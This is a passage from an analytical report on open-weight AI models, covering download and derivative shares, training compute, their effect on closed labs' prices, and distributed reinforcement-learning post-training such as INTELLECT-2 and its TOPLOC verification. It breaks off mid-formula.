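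Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are new models made by adapting an existing one. Qwen was the starting point for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These figures leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to another file format. Some spam still got through the filter and caused most of a spike in Qwen's share in June 2024.

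Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are modifying released models, but the count covers only those that people publish. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records has good reason to keep the result private.

The table compares two distributed models with centrally trained released models of similar size, and includes DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a much larger one. For the centrally trained models, the monthly figure is an average from release to May 23, 2026. For the distributed models, it is the previous month's total as shown on Hugging Face in mid-April for INTELLECT-1 and at the end of May for Covenant-72B-Chat.

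| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Total downloads by May 23, 2026 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Data centre | 7 billion | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Data centre | 8 billion | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | – | 176 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Data centre | 70 billion | 21.6 million | 1 million |
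| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Data centre | 72 billion | 6.7 million | 330,000 |
| Covenant-72B-Chat | Internet | 72 billion | – | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Data centre | 671 billion | 16.5 million | 1 million |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had almost 5,000 times as many monthly downloads as Covenant-72B-Chat, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had about 39,000 times as many as INTELLECT-1. These ratios compare a lifetime average with a single month, and the table leaves out a second version of each distributed model. But those versions would have to be thousands of times more popular to close the gap.

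The Hugging Face page for Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024) listed one fine-tuned derivative and three compressed copies almost a year and a half after the model's release. According to the page for 1Covenant's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered that model, so anyone who wanted to use it had to find hardware to run it.

Pluralis-8B was still in training in late May. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes that model's purpose as improving efficiency and stability, and calls Pluralis-13B, from September 2026, a systems test. Pluralis-13B is larger but was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, or about 4.9e21 FLOP, a sixth of the compute for Pluralis-8B. Pluralis ran these projects to develop a method, so low download counts would not mean that the method had failed. Low counts are also normal on Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*,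 a study of 851,000 models, counted 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, an average of only about 2,600 per model, and a few very popular models pull that average up.

### What the usage figures miss

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. Developers often set up automatic tests that fetch a small model again each time they change their software, which can produce thousands of downloads without any new users. A bank, however, could download a large model once and serve 50,000 employees from its own copy. The totals therefore probably overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones. They also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

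Traffic through OpenRouter reflects actual use more closely than downloads do. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. That month, DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi had 27.2%, almost all of it from a model released in December. Llama's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although it remained second in downloads.

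Llama could still have had users when it registered zero, because OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most used open models each month, and a model in eleventh place counts as zero. OpenRouter's customers may also move to a new release much sooner than a company that has built its software around an old one. Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures are strongly correlated and show the same trends. Their argument is convincing for the shift from American to Chinese models, which appears in downloads, derivatives and traffic, but less convincing for the ranking of individual developers.

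None of these sources captures private deployments well. Someone who runs a model on their own machines sends no traffic to OpenRouter and may appear on Hugging Face as one download. Yet this kind of use gives people the most independence from a lab. The figures can show that open models are popular, but not how many organizations could keep working if every outside service refused them.

### The compute behind the models

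Covenant-72B is the largest of the distributed runs described so far, but it is much smaller than the runs behind the leading open models. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the earlier figures for the distributed runs. Epoch AI marks its numbers for the three closed models as speculative.

| Model | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Distributed run | 3.1e22 | 0.06 times |
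| INTELLECT-1 | Distributed run | 6e22 | 0.13 times |
| Covenant-72B | Distributed run | 4.8e23 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open weights | 5.5e23 | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open weights | 4.2e24 | 9 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open weights | 5.8e24 | 12 times |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 1.5e25 | 31 times |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6e25 | 140 times |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0e26 | 1,000 times |

Qwen3-Max shows that Chinese companies have trained on a larger scale than these open models suggest. But Alibaba offers it only through its own service, so outsiders don't have its weights.

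Compute is a poor guide to how good a model is. If the speculative figure for Grok 4 is right, xAI used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, yet K2.5, released six months later, scored slightly higher on the ECI. Better methods and data can make up for having much less compute. A developer that starts later can also learn from what others have published or train on the outputs of stronger models.

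Training compute also doesn't explain why so few people use the distributed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took only slightly more compute to train than Covenant-72B, but it had 68.3 million downloads by May 2026. It is much easier to run, because it has less than a third as many parameters. OpenAI presumably also had better data and more experience with post-training, and it was certainly better known.

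### Many users, few suppliers

Open models are widely used, but most come from a few companies. By March 2026, Chinese developers accounted for 56% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen alone for 46%. Adapted models are even more concentrated. In February 2026, 70% of new ones were built on Chinese models, and about 69% on Qwen alone. Most recent adaptations therefore depend on one company's pretraining, which makes the hundreds of thousands of adapted models less diverse than their number may suggest.

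The largest models come from a slightly broader group. DeepSeek had 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, where Qwen was much weaker. Moonshot and Z.ai have also released leading models. All four are Chinese. On the chat rankings that Lambert and Brand followed, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026.

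American developers also release widely downloaded open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 23, 2026, six times as many as any other model between 100 and 250 billion parameters. Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM together had about 54 million downloads across all their models between August 2025 and March 2026, less than half of what Qwen had in February 2026 alone.

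The leading supplier has changed quickly. Models from the French company Mistral were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but Llama and then Qwen overtook them. By February 2026, Europe's share of new derivatives had fallen to 4%. Developers who adapt open models evidently switch suppliers quickly when a better one appears.

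## What released weights do to the price of frontier AI

Any company with enough hardware can sell access to an open model, so the companies that host it have to compete on price, and the closed labs have to compete with them. How much this holds down the labs' prices depends on whether an open model can do the customer's work. The effect is also hard to separate from the effects of better algorithms, cheaper chips and competition among the labs.

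### How an open model limits a closed lab's price

A host that charges much more than it costs to run an open model invites another host to undercut it. With enough hosts, the price should fall towards the running cost, which covers chips, electricity and staff but not training, because somebody else has already paid for that. A closed lab can charge more than the hosts, but only as much more as the buyer thinks its model is worth:

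closed price ≤ open price + extra value of the closed model

The extra value includes better answers, fewer failures, a stronger contract and avoiding the trouble of switching. Each price covers a whole job, because a model with cheap tokens may need more of them. The lab also can't charge more than the job is worth to the buyer.

In an invented example of a routine task, an insurer uses AI to sort a million emails a month, which is worth $20,000 to it. An open model does the job for $500. A closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves $300 of staff time, and comes with a contract that the insurer values at $200. The closed lab can charge up to $500 + $300 + $200 = $1,000. With no competitor, it could charge up to $20,000. If the hosts of the open model cut their price to $200, the most the lab can charge falls to $700.

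Suppose finding a fault in a chip design is worth $50,000 to a company, and only the best closed model can find it. An attempt with the open model costs $100 and fails, so the closed model's lab can charge up to $50,000. Making the open model free would not lower that limit. A rival lab with an equally good model would lower it, and so would a later open release that could find the fault.

*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reaches a similar result with a formal pricing model. When a cheap open model arrives, customers with low-value uses switch to it, while those with high-value uses stay with the closed lab. The lab's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers.

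In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the software developer Martin Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which push down the original manufacturer's price, so the company has to earn its profits on newer treatments. The comparison is loose, because a generic has the same active ingredient as the original, while an open model is a different and often weaker product. Even so, Alderson expects that a huge number of people would switch to open models if the labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, especially for less demanding work.

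### What hosts charge

There is good evidence for the first half of the mechanism. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched them to benchmark scores. Weighted by use, the price of closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens and that of open models $0.23, which is 87% less. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it.

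Open models with more hosts were also cheaper, though the correlation was only −0.23. Part of that correlation may not be due to competition, because small models are both cheaper to run and easier for a new host to offer. Comparing models of equal capability is more informative, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores.

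Competition hasn't had the same effect on the largest open models. Moonshot's own list price for Kimi K3 in September 2026 was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *RealityBench* (2026). By the earlier estimate, a fully used machine could do about $23 worth of work at these prices and cost around $4 to run. Even allowing for idle machines, the difference suggests that K3 sells for well over its running cost. Its hardware needs and licence terms keep many potential competitors out.

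### Why a 90% discount didn't win more customers

In Nagle and Yue's data, open models accounted for about 20% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding and cost less than a tenth as much, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that customers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

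They calculated that moving customers from these closed models to better and cheaper open ones would have saved about $25 billion across the whole market in 2025. This assumes that benchmark scores fully measure quality. Customers may have had good reasons to stay, such as reliability, legal terms or distrust of Chinese developers, or they may not have known about the alternatives. In either case, labs have little reason to match the prices of open models that their customers ignore.

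Demirer and colleagues found a similar reluctance to switch. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and hardly affected other developers. Most firms that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one of them.

The threat to leave has probably become more credible since then. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the software industry, put open models at 69% of the tokens in a June 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter. But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. A company can also send its cheap, repetitive work to an open model while still paying a closed lab for the rest.

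Nagle and Yue also estimated what would happen if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1% to 3.5%, partly because labs such as Google already sell small, cheap models. But the calculation assumes that labs would leave their prices unchanged, while the argument for open weights is that labs would raise them. Nagle and Yue say that cheap open models "likely" constrain closed prices, but they don't test this directly.

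### How fast prices have fallen

Researchers have measured the fall in AI prices in several ways, with very different results. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens a model used to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's capability to calculate how the average price changed at constant capability.

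| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a given score | Three years to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score, for the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Average list price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40%, or 1.7 times |

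A customer who always moved to the cheapest adequate model would have saved much more than Zhu's average suggests, while one who stayed with the same model would have saved very little, because individual models' list prices fell by only about 7% a year. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but he had token counts from only one point in time. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of a much faster fall, by a factor of 13 a year, which Zhu says his data can't test.

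### How much of the fall comes from open weights

Epoch AI's data lists the model that set each new low price for 21 combinations of benchmark and required score. Closed models set about two-thirds of the new lows, and a closed model was the cheapest at the end for 11 of the 21 combinations. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions, for example, fell from $37.50 per million tokens to $0.13 through a series of closed models from OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft's open Phi 4 then lowered it to $0.12.

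Google may have priced its small models with open competitors in mind, so this doesn't settle who caused the fall in prices. But closed labs were clearly willing to undercut one another, and prices would probably have fallen a lot even without open weights.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They reasoned that hosts of open models earn thin margins, so their prices should mostly follow technical progress. After removing the fall in hardware prices from the open-model trend, they attributed the remaining reduction of about threefold a year to better algorithms. They then divided the price fall for closed models by the fall for open ones to estimate the effect of shrinking profit margins. If closed prices fell sixfold and open prices fivefold, for instance, shrinking margins would account for a 1.2-fold fall. They found that shrinking margins had a smaller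 effect than better algorithms.

The method can't show whether open models or rival closed labs reduced the margins, since pressure from either would look the same. It could also miss part of the effect of open weights, because hosts' own margins may have shrunk during the period and because open developers publish methods that closed labs can copy to reduce their costs.

Technical progress within a single lab can produce large savings. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third of what it had been eight months earlier.

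Zhu's monthly figures come closest to testing whether prices fell when open models were released. The largest falls were in February, May and September 2025, and models added to the index that month accounted for nearly all of each fall. Most of these models were new releases, although more than half of February's were older models new to Zhu's data. DeepSeek's open R1 contributed 34% of the February fall, more than any other new release that month. In May and September, the main contributors were OpenAI's small closed models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in any of the three months, so R1's arrival did not lead to widespread cuts in their list prices.

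From January to July 2026, a period with several strong open releases, Zhu's index didn't fall. The estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been a moderate fall, and the index would miss private discounts. A lab that offers a large customer 30% off to keep it from leaving would be responding as the mechanism predicts, but its public price would stay the same.

### Price cuts in China and at OpenAI

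The Chinese price war of May 2024 is the best evidence that releasing weights directly lowers prices. DeepSeek released its open V2 model on May 6 and charged 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens. Nine days later, ByteDance launched a model at 0.8 yuan. On May 21, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models from 20 yuan to 0.5, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later said that the company had set its price slightly above its costs and hadn't expected to start a price war.

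These cuts came within about two weeks of DeepSeek's own low price, which very likely set off at least some of them. The role of the released weights is less clear, because a closed model at 1 yuan might have had the same effect. V2 was also cheap to run because its design needed much less memory for each conversation. The large cloud companies had their own reason to give up revenue, because they wanted developers to build on their platforms. The open release did make it harder for them to wait for DeepSeek to run out of money, since other hosts could have kept offering the model.

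The evidence is weaker for the early response to R1. OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1. It had already announced the model in December, so competition from DeepSeek can't explain why OpenAI developed it, though it may have affected the final price.

On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its leading reasoning model, o3, by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 for output. OpenAI said it had made its inference system more efficient and hadn't changed the model. DeepSeek had released an improved R1 two weeks earlier, so the timing also fits a response to open weights. However, Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model of similar ability, for $1.25 for input and $10 for output, and o3 still cost more than three times as much as R1 after the cut. The efficiency gain explains how OpenAI could afford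 the cut, but it probably passed the savings on because of competition, and Google was at least as close a competitor as DeepSeek.

### Closed labs' prices in 2026

If strong open models hold down frontier prices, the labs' best models should have become cheaper after the releases of GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. The AI analyst Andrew Curran told Dawn that GLM-5.2 was putting pressure on the labs' prices. The table shows list prices from *RoTA-Bench* (2026) and *RealityBench*, two papers from October. The last column is based on nine input tokens for each output token, the same mix as in Tunguz (2026).

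| Model | Access | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Mixed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $14.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $2.50 | $15.00 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2.10 |
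| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $1.00 | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.05 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open weights | $0.15 | $0.50 | $0.19 |

OpenAI's best model became more expensive. GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 in November 2025, or $2.13 in the same mix. GPT-5.6 Sol cost over three times as much, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out more than a month after K3's weights, cost nearly twice as much as Sol. This is consistent with the inequality, because Astra is also a much better model, and a larger advantage over open models allows a higher price.

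Anthropic seems to have kept its price steady. In June, *CFAgentBench* (2026) reported that running its tests on Claude Opus 4.8 cost $57, for 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. That total exactly matches a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which was also the price of Opus 5 after both open releases. Customers got a newer model for the same money, though they might have done so without the open releases.

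Google's small models fit the theory better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, cost half as much as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Open models are most likely to be good enough in this part of the market, so Google may have been responding to them. But the cut also brought Google's price from above that of GPT-5.6 Luna to below it, so competition with OpenAI is an equally good explanation. In either case, cheaper hardware or a more efficient model could have made the cut possible.

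K3 also costs more than four of the closed models in the table. It could limit what OpenAI charges for Sol, but a customer who only needs a model like Luna or Flash can already get one for less than K3. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median open model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less. The large average discount for open models is therefore a poor guide to the price of the best ones.

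### Revenue at the frontier

Cheap alternatives haven't stopped the labs from growing. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September, compared with just over $20 billion in 2025. Even if these figures are somewhat too high, customers were spending far more on closed models while open ones were only months behind.

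Revenue can rise while prices fall if customers buy enough additional tokens. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut increased use by slightly more than 10%, which would leave revenue about the same. Their estimate comes from customers moving between hosts of the same model. Moving between models is harder, so the effect on the whole market is probably smaller. Price cuts alone are unlikely to explain the growth in revenue, so much of it must come from demand for better models and new uses.

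They also found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant through 2025, even though the price of a given level of capability fell sharply. Customers used the savings to move to better models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of the best results rose by 3 to 18 times a year on the benchmarks they studied, as the leading models became larger and used more tokens to reason.

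*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of 150 questions about analog circuits, shows how the premium depends on the task. Models can now answer nearly two-thirds of the questions reliably for about a cent each. Running the whole set costs less than $3 for a score of 88% and about $8 for 95%, but gaining the last 3.5 points costs another $20. A customer who only has easier questions gains nothing from the most expensive model.

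Customers can also pay more without getting better results. The most expensive models on Razavi-Bench, recent versions of Claude Fable and Opus, cost more than twice as much as Gemini 4 Carbon and scored no higher. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on long computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra performed best, but a full run cost about $30,600, compared with $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. Astra cost an average of $664 per failed task and $101 per solved task.

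High revenue doesn't mean high profits either. Tunguz wrote in July that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter. The labs charge much more than hosts of open models, but they also pay for training, which the hosts don't.

### Which prices open weights hold down

Open weights most plausibly hold down prices for work that open models already do well, such as sorting an insurer's emails. Closed labs also compete for this work, and their small models have often been the cheapest, so prices would probably be low even without open weights. Open models would matter more if the labs stopped undercutting one another, because customers could still go to a host that didn't need any lab's permission to run them.

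Other frontier labs are the main restraint on the price of work that only the best model can do. Open weights limit how long a lab can charge a premium for that work. If an open model can find the chip company's fault six months later for $100, the lab can no longer charge close to $50,000 for it. To keep charging a premium, the lab has to stay ahead by producing models that do something new.

Nobody has yet shown that a distributed training run changed the price of any model. If one produced a downloadable model that customers wanted, hosts would compete to offer it in the same way, since the price depends on the model's quality and how many companies can run it. Covenant-72B is far behind the models in the table and has hardly any users, so no lab has a reason to respond to it. Pluralis's proposed network would put less pressure on prices than an open release of equal quality, because no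 independent host could undercut it.

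## Distributed fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on released models

A distributed network can start from an open-weight model that a company has already pretrained in its own data centres, and use its members' computers only for post-training. This avoids most of the computation. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule a 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5e24 FLOP, seven times as much as Covenant-72B. Starting from a company's model also gives the network a better base, since Covenant-72B, as Clark notes, only matches Llama 2, a model from 2023.

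### Why reinforcement learning suits slow connections

Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, and machines working on different problems don't need to communicate with each other, whereas the nodes in distributed pretraining have to keep combining their updates. Each machine downloads the current weights, generates answers and sends them to a separate trainer, which uses them to adjust the weights.

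Most of the traffic comes from workers downloading the model's weights. In INTELLECT-2, a run that Prime Intellect organized in 2025, the weights came to 62 gigabytes, while an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes as text, plus 80 kilobytes of data for checking it. A worker also needs less memory than a trainer because it doesn't store gradients or the optimizer's state. The model's 32 billion parameters fill 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* launch post, four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which have 96 gigabytes between them, were enough to take part.

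Downloading the weights is still slow. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that sending them to all the workers took an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 megabits per second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, workers keep generating attempts with an older version of the model while the new weights arrive. This works because a correct solution from a slightly outdated model is still a useful example.

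Short delays seem to do little harm. Jaghouar and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the model learned equally well from attempts up to four updates old. In *GEPO*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a 3% drop in performance with a 30-minute delay, using a method they designed for slow networks. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes an asynchronous method that helped to train a much larger model, GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. Companies with data centres can therefore use asynchronous training too, so it gives distributed networks no special advantage.

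Networks may also be able to send much less data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that about 99% of the changes in each update disappear when the weights are rounded to 16 bits for the workers' copy. The 16-bit values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. INTELLECT-2's learning rate was 0.0000003, so a weight there might need about 200 steps in the same direction to reach the next value. Sending only the changes that survive rounding reduced traffic more than 100-fold in a working network. At INTELLECT-2's connection speeds, that would cut the 14 minutes to less than ten seconds.

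### One cycle of training

Each cycle of INTELLECT-2 had six steps:

1. The trainer sent its newest weights to relay servers, and the workers downloaded them.
2. The workers generated 16 attempts at each problem.
3. A program gave each attempt 1 point if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Code had to pass every test to earn the point.
4. Validators checked that the workers had run the right model.
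5. The trainer compared the 16 attempts at each problem and calculated how much better or worse each one was than the group's average.
6. The trainer used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems, to update the weights. It then sent them out again.

In the main run, downloading the weights took 14 minutes, collecting enough checked attempts took about 29 minutes, and training on them took 21 minutes. A cycle would have taken 64 minutes if each stage had waited for the one before.

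The fifth and sixth steps use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If a group has G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The trainer then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It does this by increasing:

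J = average over attempts i and tokens t of min(rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability at the start of the update. INTELLECT-2 used an ε of 0.2, so the clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a correct attempt has become 1.2 times as likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, which limits how much a single batch can change the model.

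The formula has no such limit for a token in a wrong attempt. If that token became 100 times as likely, it would contribute 100 × −0.58 = −58 and could overwhelm everything else in the batch. Jaghouar and colleagues found that these large values destabilized training, so they capped the ratio at 4 for wrong attempts, which limits the contribution to −2.3.

If all 16 attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. INTELLECT-2 discarded such groups and had the workers keep generating attempts until there were enough groups with differing rewards. This wastes some of the workers' compute but saves the trainer's, which suits a network with many workers and a single trainer.

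### Checking strangers' work

A dishonest worker could save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model and claiming to have run the right one. TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) detects this by recording a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations.

After every 32 tokens, the worker picks out the 128 largest numbers in the output of the model's last layer. It uses the largest because they vary least between chips, which round numbers slightly differently. Storing each value with its position would take 128 × 6 = 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients, which reduces the fingerprint to 258 bytes.

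A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the largest values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. A cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, but they calculate that it would take about 23 days to produce one for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

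The fingerprint proves that the right model processed the text, but not that the text was generated by that model. A worker could generate an answer with a small model and then run it through the large one to obtain a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2's validators also checked whether the large model could plausibly have generated those tokens. To stop workers from ending answers early, the validators required the final token to have a probability above 10% under the model. A formula assigned the problems so that workers couldn't pick easy ones. If a submission failed, the network penalized and removed the worker.

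These checks appear to have at least one gap. The workers calculated the rewards themselves, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only a check that the reported values were within the allowed range. A worker could report 1 point for a wrong answer and pass this check, so catching the false reward would require scoring the answer again.

### INTELLECT-2

The base model was QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had built on Qwen2.5 and already trained with reinforcement learning. Over two weeks, Prime Intellect ran several experiments on it with 285,000 mathematics and coding problems. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part. But one person can run many nodes, and Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors by name in their paper, at least two of whom appear to have co-written it.

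They report that generating attempts used 4.5 times as much compute as training on them. This is surprisingly high, since training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. If the figure counts operations the chips performed, the workers generated more than 13 tokens for each one the trainer used. Discarded attempts could explain part of this. The figure may also be closer to chip time than to operations, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

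The model got better at its training problems, but it improved only slightly on other tests.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

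Each AIME test has 30 questions, so the largest gain amounts to less than one more correct answer. The run also failed at a second goal, letting users set how long the model thinks. Jaghouar and colleagues subtracted 0.0003 points for every token an answer was over or under its target length, but training ended before the model learned to keep to the target.

The INTELLECT-2 report attributes the small gains to QwQ-32B's previous reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. That earlier training may also have made the model harder to train further. QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than another 32-billion-parameter model that was built on the same Qwen2.5 base but had not been through reinforcement learning.

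The run was also small. Even with a cycle every 22 minutes for the full two weeks and attempts averaging 10,000 tokens, it would have used about 4e22 FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute Alibaba used to pretrain the base model. INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that the system works, but it is a poor test of how much a long distributed run could improve a model.

In April 2025, before INTELLECT-2's results came out, Clark (2025) suggested that loose federations of organizations pooling their computers could become a new kind of AI developer if models like it proved good and economically valuable. Few people seem to have found INTELLECT-2 valuable, as Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* collection on Hugging Face showed what appear to be 25 recent downloads of the model in July 2026.

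### Later projects

Prime Intellect's next project used a distributed network to produce training data. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes how 1,253 chips generated four million worked solutions in three days. Some of the chips were in gaming cards, but 736 (59%) were H100s or H200s in eight-chip servers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open model, wrote the solutions meant for teaching smaller models. It was too large for many of the machines, so groups of machines split it between them. TOPLOC checks typically took 25 times less compute than generating the text again, and Prime Intellect counted 37 false alarms.

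Prime Intellect said that it would use this data in its next distributed reinforcement learning run. But it trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, in an ordinary cluster, starting from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Nous Research, which also promotes distributed training, likewise post-trained Hermes 4 centrally, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 for the largest versions.

In Gensyn's RL Swarm, each participant trains their own small model and shares its attempts with the others, so participants never have to agree on a single set of weights. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. When half of each model's training examples came from the others, the total reward was 94% higher than when the models trained alone. When three-quarters did, the gain fell to 68% and learning became less stable.

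Part of that gain may have come from selection rather than sharing. Models in the swarm could discard attempts that provided no training signal and choose replacements from a larger pool, while models training alone had to use whatever they generated. In a public trial with thousands of nodes, Qwen2.5-0.5B again learned more in the swarm, but the stronger Qwen3-0.6B did just as well alone. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* page lists the project as paused, with no official swarms running.

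Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that pays contributors and publishes its training measurements live. *ECHO-2* (2026) tries to cut costs by generating attempts on distributed machines instead of data-centre chips, while one central trainer does the learning. Users can limit how outdated the workers' weights may be. The paper reports substantial savings with no loss of quality.

*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes a small experiment at Pluralis that trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. Fourteen Macs in France, Switzerland, Ireland and Canada generated attempts, and a single B200 chip trained the model on them. The model's success rate on new questions, with one attempt each, rose from 29% to 63%. This is a far larger gain than INTELLECT-2 made on any test, probably because Miahi's model had much more to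 learn about its task.

### What training can add to a base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The answer affects how much a network that relies on someone else's base model could improve that model.

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

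1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

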